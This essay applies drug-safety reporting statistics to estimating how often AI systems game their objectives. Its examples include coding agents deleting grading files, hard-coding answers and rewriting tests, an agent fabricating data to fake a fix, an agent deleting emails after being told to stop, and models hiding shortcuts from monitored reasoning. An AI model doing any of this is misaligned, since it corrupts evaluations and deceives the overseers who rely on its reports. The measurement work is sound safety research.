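The same problem would arise with different kinds of gaming. Suppose a coding agent deletes the files used to grade it in 10 runs and writes the expected answers directly into its code in 1,000 runs. Deleted files are hard to miss, so users report half of the deletions but only 0.5% of the hard-coded answers. Each kind produces five reports. Multiplying by 17, the factor derived from the medical median, gives an estimate of 85 cases for each kind. That is over eight times the true number of deletions and less than a tenth of the true number of hard-coded answers.

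### Why people do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of attitudes that stop doctors from reporting adverse drug reactions, later called the "seven deadly sins". *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) uses a version amended in 1986 and 1996. The right-hand column below gives plausible parallels for gaming, but no survey has tested them in this setting.

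| Attitude | A doctor who sees a reaction | A programmer who sees gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Believes that only safe drugs reach the market | Assumes the model's developer already knows |
| Diffidence | Hesitates to report a mere suspicion | Can't tell whether it was gaming or an ordinary bug |
| Ignorance | Doesn't know what to report | Doesn't know that anyone collects cases |
| Indifference | Doesn't feel responsible for adding to medical knowledge | Thinks this is a job for researchers |
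| Lethargy | Lacks time or interest, or puts it off | Fixes the code and moves on |
| Greed | Wants payment for reporting | Gets nothing for writing the case up |
| Fear and guilt | Fears a lawsuit, or feels guilty about the treatment | Fears exposing private code or looking careless |

Aung and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies in which ignorance was the attitude most often associated with under-reporting, at 95%, followed by lethargy at 77% and diffidence at 72%. Fear was much less common, at 24%. Their own list of reasons also includes ambition, meaning that people hold cases back to publish themselves, an incentive AI researchers share.

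In another study that Aung and colleagues cite, about 76% of physicians said they would not report a reaction because it was already well known, and 71% because it was too trivial. In the eye-drop study, reactions missing from the product information made up 25% of spontaneous reports about the glaucoma drops but only 3% of the reactions patients mentioned in the calls.

If people treat gaming the same way, the reporting fraction will fall as a behaviour becomes familiar. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test is probably less newsworthy the thousandth time than the first. If the number of gaming events doubled each year while the reporting fraction halved, the number of reports would stay flat.

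Inman's list also takes for granted that the doctor has noticed the reaction and suspects the drug. Miller and colleagues point out that this can fail even for a severe illness, since the neurologist who treats Guillain-Barré syndrome may not know that the patient was recently vaccinated. The reporting fraction is therefore the product of two shares:

**reporting fraction = share of events noticed × share of noticed events reported**

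If users notice 10% of gaming events and report 5% of those, the reporting fraction is 0.5%. Even if users reported every event they noticed, the fraction would only rise to 10%.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

When no fuller count exists, capture-recapture can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists. To count the fish in a lake, for example, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

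With case lists, being on the first list serves as the mark. If the first list has n1 cases, the second has n2 and m cases are on both, then m / n2 estimates the share of all cases that the first list contains. The estimated total is:

**N = n1 × n2 / m**

In a 2001 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Verstraeten and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that VAERS had received 47% of the cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after a rotavirus vaccine. The condition suits the method fairly well because a child with a blocked bowel usually ends up in hospital, where doctors can confirm the diagnosis.

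For example, if one list of gaming cases has 60 entries, another has 40, and 20 cases appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120. The two lists contain 80 different cases between them, so about 40 are missing from both.

This assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose the second compiler takes 30 entries from the first list and finds ten more independently, five of which are also on the first list. The overlap is now 35. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 35, or about 69, although the true total is still 120. The lists contain 65 different cases, so only about four seem to be missing.

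The wrong estimate also looks more precise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 146 for the independent lists and 65 to 73 for the copied ones. The second interval does not contain the true total.

This method is poorly suited to real gaming lists, since Krakovna's list began as a merger of earlier ones. If her list had 60 entries, including all 40 from an earlier list, comparing the two would give an overlap of 40 and an estimated total of 60, which would imply that no cases were missing.

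Two compilers who never read each other's work can still produce dependent lists, because both are likely to prefer striking cases. Suppose there are 100 striking cases and 1,000 dull ones. The first list includes 50% of the striking cases and the second includes 30%, while each includes 1% of the dull ones. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries, and they share about 15. The formula gives a total of about 159, but the true total is 1,100.

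The estimate can also be too high. If one compiler deliberately leaves out cases that others have published, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of five instead of 20 would raise the estimate from 120 to 480. Failing to recognise the same case under two descriptions has a similar effect. If the lists share 20 cases but the analyst matches only 15, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still have to make assumptions about the cases that appear on none.

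Capture-recapture can at best estimate how many noticeable cases exist. If another 1,000 agents gamed their tests and left no visible sign, neither compiler could have listed them, and the estimate would still be 120. For lists like Krakovna's, the method would also estimate the number of distinct exploits, not the number of runs in which they occurred, so the result could not be used as the number of events when calculating a gaming rate.

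### A direct test with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a voluntary collection of AI cases with a mandatory record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days or face penalties. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

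The news-based series had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the mandatory series had between 0 and 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none). Delays in news coverage did not explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

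The researchers also assigned each month of each series to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the series' level and trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

Part of that low score comes from the classification. The news-based series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months were put in a category that included no months from the mandatory series, so the two series could not agree there. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

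Small numbers also weaken the correlation. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and each had the same 8% chance of being covered by newspapers, the expected correlation between monthly collisions and monthly news reports would be only about 0.44. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so small numbers are unlikely to fully explain it.

Another part of the explanation is that the two series count different things. The news-based series includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Dividing one count by the other therefore does not give a reporting fraction.

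The clearest evidence of divergence involves Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its mandatory collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in news coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the database did not reflect the fall in Cruise's collisions.

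The comparison is a reason not to treat a rise or fall in the number of entries on a list of gaming cases as a trend in the behaviour, especially if the entries come from the news. The news-based count did not track the number of crashes, even though crashes leave damage and often have witnesses, and gaming is usually harder to see than a crash.

It does not show what fraction of gaming cases are reported, or even whether gaming lists perform better or worse. Krakovna's list draws largely on research, and a curator who read every paper in one field might find most of its published cases. Abraham and colleagues also argue that experts can learn more from a case collection than its counts show. By reading the self-driving incidents, they identified when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. They acknowledge that these events changed the number of cars on the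 road, not how risky each car was.

### When visible cases fall but hidden ones rise

The reporting fraction can also fall because an AI system's output reveals less about what it does. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can search that text for signs of gaming. If a developer tries to discourage shortcuts by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions one, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, but it may also learn to leave them out of its reasoning.

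As an invented example, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks before the penalty and mentioned 90 of them in its reasoning. After the penalty, it took 80 and mentioned 36. A case collection built by reading the model's reasoning would show a 60% fall, although the total fell by only 20%. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 10 to 44.

The reporting fraction in this example drops from 90% to 45%. An analyst who kept using the old fraction would estimate 40 shortcuts after the penalty, which is half the true number. Noticing the change would require checking what the model did as well as what it wrote, for example by comparing the files before and after each run.

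## Separating publicity from a real increase

In the running example, model A games its objective in 1% of 10 million runs, and users report one gaming event in 10,000, so we expect 10 reports. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a story about a coding agent that deleted the tests it was supposed to pass. Users start looking for this kind of behaviour, and the reporting fraction triples to 3 in 10,000. We now expect 30 reports from the next 10 million runs, although the model still games its objective in 1% of runs.

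The rise from 10 to 30 is statistically significant. If nothing had changed, the later period would receive 30 or more of the 40 reports only about once in 900 tries. But the test can't identify what changed. The expected number would also be 30 if the gaming rate had tripled to 3%, or if people had run the model 30 million times. With 30 million runs, there would be three times as many gaming events, but each run would be no more likely to involve one.

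### How attention changes reporting

Patient support groups can cause stimulated reporting, as can publicity, warnings and litigation, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) note in *Stimulated Reporting*. Notoriety bias is narrower and occurs when publicity inflates the reports linking one drug to one reaction. Doctors who have read about the link look harder for the reaction, and may blame the drug when something else is responsible. Jordan, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, cite 81 patients with osteonecrosis of the jaw, in which bone tissue dies. The patients had taken bisphosphonates, which strengthen bone, along with chemotherapy or corticosteroids, but only the bisphosphonates were blamed.

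Notoriety can raise the number of false reports as well as the fraction of real cases that get reported. After a famous story about model A, for example, its users might start to describe ordinary bugs as gaming. Notoriety also distorts comparisons between one system's mix of reports and another's.

The Weber effect, as usually summarised, is that reports about a new drug rise for about two years after approval and then fall quickly. J.C.P. Weber described the pattern in 1984 for a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers in the UK. If AI models followed it, a newly released model would look worse than an older one with the same gaming rate.

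### What happened after safety warnings

Several studies have found that reports rise after a warning. In the French pharmacovigilance database, reports of rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breakdown linked to statins, more than doubled after publicity in 2001. Jordan and colleagues say such rises may reflect what doctors have learned rather than more reactions. Hoffman and colleagues list other examples, including an Italian study in which three of four regulatory warnings led to more reports, and a Dutch study that found that media coverage influenced reports linking antihistamines to irregular heartbeats.

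Most of these studies looked at a single drug or drug group, which researchers may have picked because something striking had happened. Hoffman and colleagues wanted to know how common the effect was, so they compared the number of FAERS reports before and after FDA alerts for 100 drugs. They also assigned some of the drugs a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. If reports rose as much after the sham date as after the real alert, the alert was probably not the cause.

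Only 43 of the drugs had been on the market long enough for a sham alert. The researchers made the same comparison for 61 pairs of a drug and the specific reaction that its alert had mentioned:

| Reports compared | Period before and after | Rose by 1% or more (real, sham) | Rose by 50% or more (real, sham) | Median change (real, sham) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports for 43 drugs | Two quarters | 21, 25 | 7, 7 | +1%, +9% |
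| All reports for 43 drugs | Four quarters | 24, 28 | 12, 12 | +5%, +30% |
| The named reaction, 61 pairs | Two quarters | 26, 25 | 10, 14 | −3%, 0% |
| The named reaction, 61 pairs | Four quarters | 30, 49 | 17, 33 | −5%, +59% |

Real alerts raised reports no more than sham alerts did. Reports did rise sharply for a few drugs, and Hoffman and colleagues note in a supplement that most of these cases involved heart or blood-vessel reactions. For seven drugs, reports rose by half after a real alert. Such rises were equally common without an alert, but someone who looked only at those seven drugs would have blamed publicity.

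The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. The four quarters after a sham alert are the same four quarters just before the real one. Reports of the named reaction were therefore growing fast before the FDA's alert, and then stopped growing. The FDA may have issued some alerts because reports were rising. If so, the sham period doesn't reliably show what would have happened without an alert.

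The study could also have missed some stimulated reporting. It left out the quarter in which the alert appeared, so it would not have caught a burst of reports that faded within weeks. It excluded drug-reaction pairs with fewer than five reports in the quarter before the alert, which had the most room to increase. It also did not adjust for prescriptions, which often fall after a warning. If prescriptions fell by a third while the reporting fraction rose by half, the number of reports would stay the same. Four of the five authors worked for a private company, AdverseEvents, Inc.

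Lawyers' advertising is another plausible trigger, since it tells viewers about a reaction and gives them a number to call. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020) tested this with 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs over one year, comparing weekly and monthly report counts with the volume of advertising, Google searches, media coverage and FDA safety actions. According to Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, reports were associated with FDA actions and Google searches but not with the advertising, even after allowing for delays of up to two months. However, Brennan (2019), in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, describes a letter in which two FDA officials say that reports submitted in connection with lawsuits can affect signal detection.

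### Whether reports peak after launch

The Weber effect is also less consistent than its reputation suggests. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System*, counted 334,984 FAERS reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the next 13. For 42 drugs, the researchers could test for a trend between the eighth and sixteenth quarters, when reports should fall under the Weber effect. They found a significant trend for 20 drugs, and only six of those trends were downward.

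Weber's original finding was narrower than the usual summary. He attributed the fall to fewer reports of mild or trivial reactions and said that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British doctors at the time were also told to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which alone could have produced a peak at that point.

Hoffman and colleagues had no usage data, so they could not calculate reporting rates. If the number of patients had doubled while reports stayed level, the reporting rate would have halved, and a Weber effect would have been present but hidden. They cite a related study that adjusted for usage and still found no Weber effect.

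A Japanese study suggests that organised reporting efforts can affect when reports arrive. For the first six months after a drug's launch in Japan, company representatives visit hospitals every two to four weeks to collect suspected reactions. In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) examined five drugs and found that reports for three of them peaked during those six months. Nearly all new drugs in Japan get these visits, so the researchers could not compare them with drugs that did not. Reports for another of the five drugs climbed after about 13 months, mainly because regulators had lifted a two-week limit on prescriptions and many more people were taking it.

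AI developers sometimes run similar campaigns, for example by inviting users to report problems with a new model. A peak in reports soon after release could come from the campaign, from curious early users, or from real flaws that the developer later fixed. An analyst could not tell which from the shape of the curve alone.

### Checks on a sudden rise

The simplest check is to compare reports from before and after the publicity. If reports of gaming by model A had been steady at 10 a month and jumped to 30 in the week after the newspaper story, publicity would be a good explanation. If they had already reached 25 before the story appeared, the story can't have caused most of the rise and may have been a response to it.

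This comparison is more informative with a control series, which tracks reports of something that gets the same attention as the suspected problem but does not share the hazard. Suppose users of model A also report slow responses, and the company's measurements show that response times haven't changed. If these reports rise from 200 to 400 after the story, users have probably become about twice as likely to report problems in general. Dividing the threefold rise in gaming reports by two leaves an unexplained rise of 1.5 times. Because there are so few gaming reports, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.1, so the unexplained rise could easily be chance. If the story also made users think about gaming in particular, the reports of slow responses would not capture its whole effect on gaming reports.

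Analysts should also date cases by when the event happened, because publicity prompts people to report old events. Suppose model A normally gets 10 reports a month, and 30 arrive in June after the story. If 12 of them describe events from January to May, redating leaves 18 for June and raises the average for the earlier months to about 12. June's count is then about 1.5 times the earlier average instead of three times. Self-driving incidents showed a downward trend when counted by report date, but an upward one when Abraham and colleagues modeled them by the date they occurred.

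When cases are counted by the date they happened, the counts for the most recent months are too low until the late reports come in. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which scales up recent counts using past delays. If 40% of reports usually arrive within a month of the event, and four have arrived after one month, the estimated total is 4 / 0.4, or 10.

That correction assumes that delays stay the same, but publicity may change them. In the Japanese study, reporters sent in reactions sooner during the months when company staff were visiting. Suppose a newspaper story raised the share of reports arriving within a month from 40% to 80%. After a month, 8 of an eventual 10 reports would be in, but an analyst who still divided by 0.4 would expect 20 and so exaggerate the rise.

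### Scheming reports on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried to build something like a spontaneous reporting system for AI from posts on X. They compare their approach to the Yellow Card scheme, where patients' reports are worth analysing even though no individual report is guaranteed to be reliable. They looked for "scheming-related" incidents, which include misaligned behaviour that isn't hidden and hidden behaviour that isn't clearly misaligned. Some of these would also count as gaming. In one, a coding agent repeatedly said that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to make the fix appear to work.

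The researchers searched for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They then narrowed these down in stages:

| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
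| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means the post contains a transcript or screenshot and scheming-related behaviour explains it better than an ordinary mistake, although the evidence may be partial or raise credibility concerns. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter scorer could have removed most of them. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code from a widely used software library.

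To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an average of two people's scores is usually less erratic than one person's and therefore easier to match. The 0.77 may also be inflated, because the researchers picked Claude Opus 4.6 for doing best of nine models on these same posts.

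Even perfect results on 52 posts would not show how many of the 895 are genuine. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts that reached the second model passed, so a small error rate could account for many of those that did. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 would be false reports. A model with an error rate above 5% could still make no errors on 52 posts. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the sample was not representative.

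The duplicates clearly show the effect of publicity. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one incident, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite being told to stop. The researchers merged those 112 into one. To find duplicates, they first merged posts with similar wording, then merged posts that named the same product and type of action within 60 days, and finally checked every group of three or more by hand.

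Some duplicates survived the hand check, which counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents. Two of the posts describe the deletion of a production database, and two others describe the same wiped codebase. The database deletion also appears to be the one *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period. A few errors like this could not produce the large rise the study found, but they show why posts need event dates.

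### What the fivefold rise means

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the difference in daily counts had a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. But as in the running example, the p-value can't be used to tell which part of the reports equation changed.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two control series to test whether people were just talking more about AI misbehaviour. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7 times, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3 times. Incidents nearly tripled as a share of the screened posts. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% a month after adjusting for both control series.

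This is good evidence that general attention did not cause the whole rise. False positives don't obviously explain it either. If the scoring wrongly accepted one screened post in 1,000 throughout, false incidents would make up about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last. Genuine incidents would then have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266. False positives could have caused the rise only if they became a much larger share of screened posts over time.

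Neither control series measures how much people were using agents. Several agents and agent-capable models came out during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. OpenClaw was released in November 2025 and appears in several of the incidents. More agent runs would produce more incidents even if each run were as likely to go wrong as before. General complaints about AI may not grow as fast, because many come from people who have never used an agent.

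The control series also can't detect a change in the quality of posts. Any post without a transcript or a screenshot of one scores zero, and clear evidence raises the score. If programmers started posting full terminal logs instead of jokes with pictures, more posts would score 5 even if the agents' behaviour had not changed.

Together, these changes could account for the whole increase without being very large. Dividing the 4.9-fold increase by the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts leaves a factor of about 2.9. If agent runs doubled and users became 45% more likely to post convincing evidence of an incident, those two changes would explain the rest (2 × 1.45 = 2.9). The doubling and the 45% are invented, but the study has no data that would rule them out.

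Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the rise in reported incidents could come from greater use of agents, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to scheme, and that their method can't reliably track that tendency over time. Elsewhere they say that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling, which is harder to defend without knowing the number of runs. The evidence is stronger for a rise in total incidents than for a rise per run, because use has very likely grown, and that would raise the total.

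A better control series would be screenshots of agents making ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a file name. These would come from the same programmers, and their number would also increase with the growth of the products and the habit of posting logs. If they also rose about fivefold, the rise in scheming-related incidents would need no special explanation. If they only doubled, a change in the agents' behaviour would become more plausible, although publicity about scheming could still have made people more eager to post about it than about ordinary mistakes.

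### Adjusting deepfake counts for searches and software

Abraham and colleagues attempted a more ambitious correction for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). Most deepfake incidents are deliberate misuse by people, not gaming, but the counting problem is the same. The AI Incident Database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. The number was very low until 2023, when it surged along with public interest in generative AI.

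The researchers first corrected for late reports. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day, and about 98% of incidents have entered the database within four months, so they scaled up the counts for only the last four months, by up to five times for the latest. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated exposure from the stars given to eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and halved each star's weight every two years. For publicity, they used the worldwide volume of Google searches for "deepfake".

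A regression combined these into an expected number of incidents for each month:

**log(expected incidents) = constant + time trend + 0.633 × search interest + log(exposure)**

Search interest is measured in standard deviations from its average. A month one standard deviation above average has e^0.633, or 1.88, times as many expected incidents as an average month with the same exposure and time trend. If the model predicts five incidents at average search interest, it predicts about nine in the month with higher interest, so nine actual incidents would not be a warning sign. The researchers treated any excess over the expected number as a sign of higher risk.

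The 1.88 estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with publicity having no effect on the count or quadrupling it. Adjusting for searches can also remove part of the real increase along with the publicity, because a shocking deepfake can itself cause millions of searches, as probably happened with the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. The same doubt applies to the link between Google searches and FAERS reports, since people may search for a drug because it has made them ill.

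After the adjustments, Abraham and colleagues found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. They call the change irreversible and say it held up under different settings. The shift from a lower to a higher level did hold up, but its date varied. Changing how fast the stars lose weight moved the shift to between September 2021 and February 2022, and dividing the data into five periods instead of three put the main jump in January 2023.

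Another difficulty is that the expected number already includes a smooth time trend that allows incidents to accelerate, so the model treats part of any steady growth in risk as normal. The result measures departures from that trend rather than the level of risk. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that no statistical adjustment can fully separate a real increase from contributors searching harder during a wave of publicity, and that the early years probably show too few incidents because newspapers paid less attention to deepfakes then.

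The last eight months of data show how much the adjusted risk depends on the measure used to estimate exposure. From February to September 2025, the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest of any period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the weighted number of GitHub stars had also grown. A star records that someone liked a program, not how many deepfakes they made with it. If use of the programs grew more slowly than the stars, the risk per use could have been rising while the adjusted figure looked normal.

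## Comparing the mix of reports between systems

An analyst can compare a drug's reports with those about other drugs even without knowing how many people use each one. If one complaint makes up most of the reports about one drug but hardly any of the reports about others, that is a reason to look into the drug. Disproportionality analysis quantifies this comparison using only the reports.

Comparing shares of reports also removes one of the distortions in raw counts. If users of AI model B report every kind of failure twice as readily as other users, B will have twice as many reports of each kind as it otherwise would, but gaming will still make up the same share of them.

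### The two-by-two table

Rifabutin is an antibiotic that doctors gave people with HIV to prevent a bacterial infection. A notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC's *Uveitis Associated with Rifabutin Therapy*, linked it to uveitis, an inflammation of the eye that can cause loss of vision. A lecture by the statistician Andy Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, uses these report counts:

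| | Uveitis | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 (a) | 14 (b) | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 (c) | 591,958 (d) | 592,712 |

Uveitis makes up 75% of the reports about rifabutin and 0.13% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

**PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 586**

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Rifabutin has 41 uveitis reports to 14 others, and the other drugs have 754 to 591,958:

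**ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = 2,299**

The two measures are close when the reaction is a small part of every drug's reports. They are far apart here because most rifabutin reports are about uveitis.

Neither number measures risk, because the table doesn't show how many patients took the drug. A PRR of 586 does not mean that rifabutin makes uveitis 586 times as likely. Another 550 rifabutin reports about rashes and nausea would have lowered the PRR to 53 without changing the number of uveitis reports.

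Both ratios have a standard 95% interval. For the PRR, *A real-world study of ublituximab*, an analysis of reports about a multiple sclerosis drug, gives the standard error of its logarithm as:

**SE = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]**

Dividing and multiplying the PRR by e^(1.96 × SE) gives the lower and upper ends of its interval, about 494 and 695 for rifabutin. The ROR's standard error is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and its interval runs from about 1,250 to 4,240. These intervals allow for chance but not for biased reporting.

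### The usual rule for flagging a pair

A large database contains far too many drug-reaction pairs for anyone to read about them all. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a minimum standard for the pairs that deserve a closer look:

- at least three reports of the reaction with the drug
- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4

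Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from the counts we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value of 4 or more would come up a little less than once in 20 times. Rifabutin's chi-squared is about 22,740.

Evans and colleagues applied the rule to Yellow Card reports from 1996 to 1998 on 15 newly marketed drugs, chosen because they had the most reports. It flagged 481 pairs. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

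The 70% is reassuring, because a rule that picked out noise would not keep finding known side effects. But doctors may report a side effect more readily once they know about it, so the rule may do worse on unknown ones. The percentages also don't show how many real side effects the rule missed.

Many analysts flag a pair when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and the pair has at least three or five reports. Checking many pairs this way produces false alarms. With 50 AI models and 40 kinds of failure there are 2,000 pairs, and if no model differed from the rest, about 2.5% of them, or 50, would pass the interval test by chance. The minimum number of reports would remove some of these. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) warn in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that the PRR and ROR can inflate the share of false discoveries because they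 treat each pair separately.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between disproportionate reporting, signals and risk, which papers often confuse. A flag from the calculation is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Before calling it a signal, assessors check whether the reaction is already known and read the underlying reports. Neither is a measure of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm in patients.

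### How fixing bugs can create a flag

In the running example, AI model A has 10 gaming reports and B has 5. Suppose A also has 190 reports of other failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, and B has 45. B's developer then fixes some bugs unrelated to gaming, and over the next period of the same length B gets only 15 reports of other failures. A's report counts don't change.

| | Gaming reports | Other reports | Gaming share | B's PRR | Chi-squared |
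|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 190 | 5% | | |
| Model B before the fixes | 5 | 45 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Model B after the fixes | 5 | 15 | 25% | 5.0 | 11 |

Before the fixes, B has enough reports and a high enough PRR, but its chi-squared is too low for a flag. Afterwards it meets all three criteria, so the rule flags it for gaming. The fixes made B more reliable without changing how often it games its objective, which is still 5% of runs. Some analysts use Yates's correction, which lowers chi-squared when counts are small. With it, chi-squared is 1.0 before the fixes and 8.5 after, and B is still flagged only after the fixes.

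An increase in other complaints can also lower the PRR. If a server outage had added 200 complaints to B's original 45, gaming would have fallen to 2% of its reports and the PRR to 0.4. Notoriety bias can also produce a flag. If a newspaper story tripled B's gaming reports from 5 to 15 while its other reports stayed at 45, the PRR would be 5.0, the same as after the bug fixes.

The PRR moves in this way because it is really a ratio of two other ratios:

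**PRR = (ratio of gaming reports per run) / (ratio of all reports per run)**

B had five gaming reports per million runs and A had one, so the top ratio was 5. Before the fixes, B had 50 reports of all kinds per million runs and A had 20, so the bottom ratio was 2.5 and the PRR was 2.0. After the fixes, both models had 20 reports of all kinds per million runs, and the PRR was 5.0. That happens to equal the true ratio of their gaming rates, 5% to 1%, but someone with only the reports could not know which PRR was right.

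### Whether the odds ratio does better

The bottom ratio of the ROR counts only reports of other failures. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* argues that this is an important improvement over the PRR. The paper compares the PRR to the proportional mortality ratio, an old measure from death registries that has the same weakness. It concludes that the PRR does not estimate relative risk, but that the ROR can if the database is treated as the source for a case-control study.

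A case-control study compares the share of people with a condition who took a drug to the share of people without the condition who took it. The second group shows how common the drug is in the population. A report database has no such group, so researchers have to use reports of other problems to estimate how common the drug is. This works if people report those problems at the same rate per use for every product.

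Model A has 19 reports of other failures per million runs. If B also had 19, the ROR would be (5 × 190) / (10 × 19), which is exactly 5.0, and the PRR would be about 4.2. But B had 45 before the fixes, which gives an ROR of 2.1 (too low), and 15 afterwards, which gives 6.3 (too high).

Some specialists reject the comparison with case-control studies. In *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), who work for the drug company Takeda, object to calling the other reports "non-cases" or a "comparator", because this implies a control group that nobody selected. The objection seems right for AI failures, because there is no obvious reason for crashes per run to be equal across models, and developers work hard to make their own models crash less.

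### Why small counts need shrinkage

Other measures compare the number of reports of an event for a product with the number expected if the two were unrelated. The expected number is the product's total reports times the event's total reports, divided by the total number of reports. For B before the fixes, that is 50 × 15 / 250, or 3.

Grieve points out that one report against 0.01 expected and 100 reports against 1 expected both give a ratio of 100. The first ratio could come from a single mistaken or duplicate report. A database with thousands of drugs has a huge number of drug-reaction pairs with tiny expected counts, so ranking pairs by ratio alone would put many flukes at the top. Shrinkage moves each ratio towards 1, and further when there are fewer data.

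The information component (IC) is the logarithm, to base 2, of observed over expected reports. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. A common version adds half a report to both counts:

**IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]**

The single report now gives a ratio of 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9, instead of 100. The hundred reports give 100.5 / 1.5, or 67. Analysts usually flag a pair if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0. The lower end is about −2.2 for the single report and 5.8 for the hundred. For model B after the bug fixes, the lower end is almost exactly 0, so its flag is borderline here, although it seemed to meet the PRR rule easily.

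The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) shrinks each ratio by an amount estimated from the database itself. As a simplified example, suppose an analyst estimates from all the pairs in a database that 99% have a true ratio of 1 and 1% have a true ratio of 10. One pair has one report against 0.1 expected, and another has ten reports against 1 expected, so both have a raw ratio of 10.

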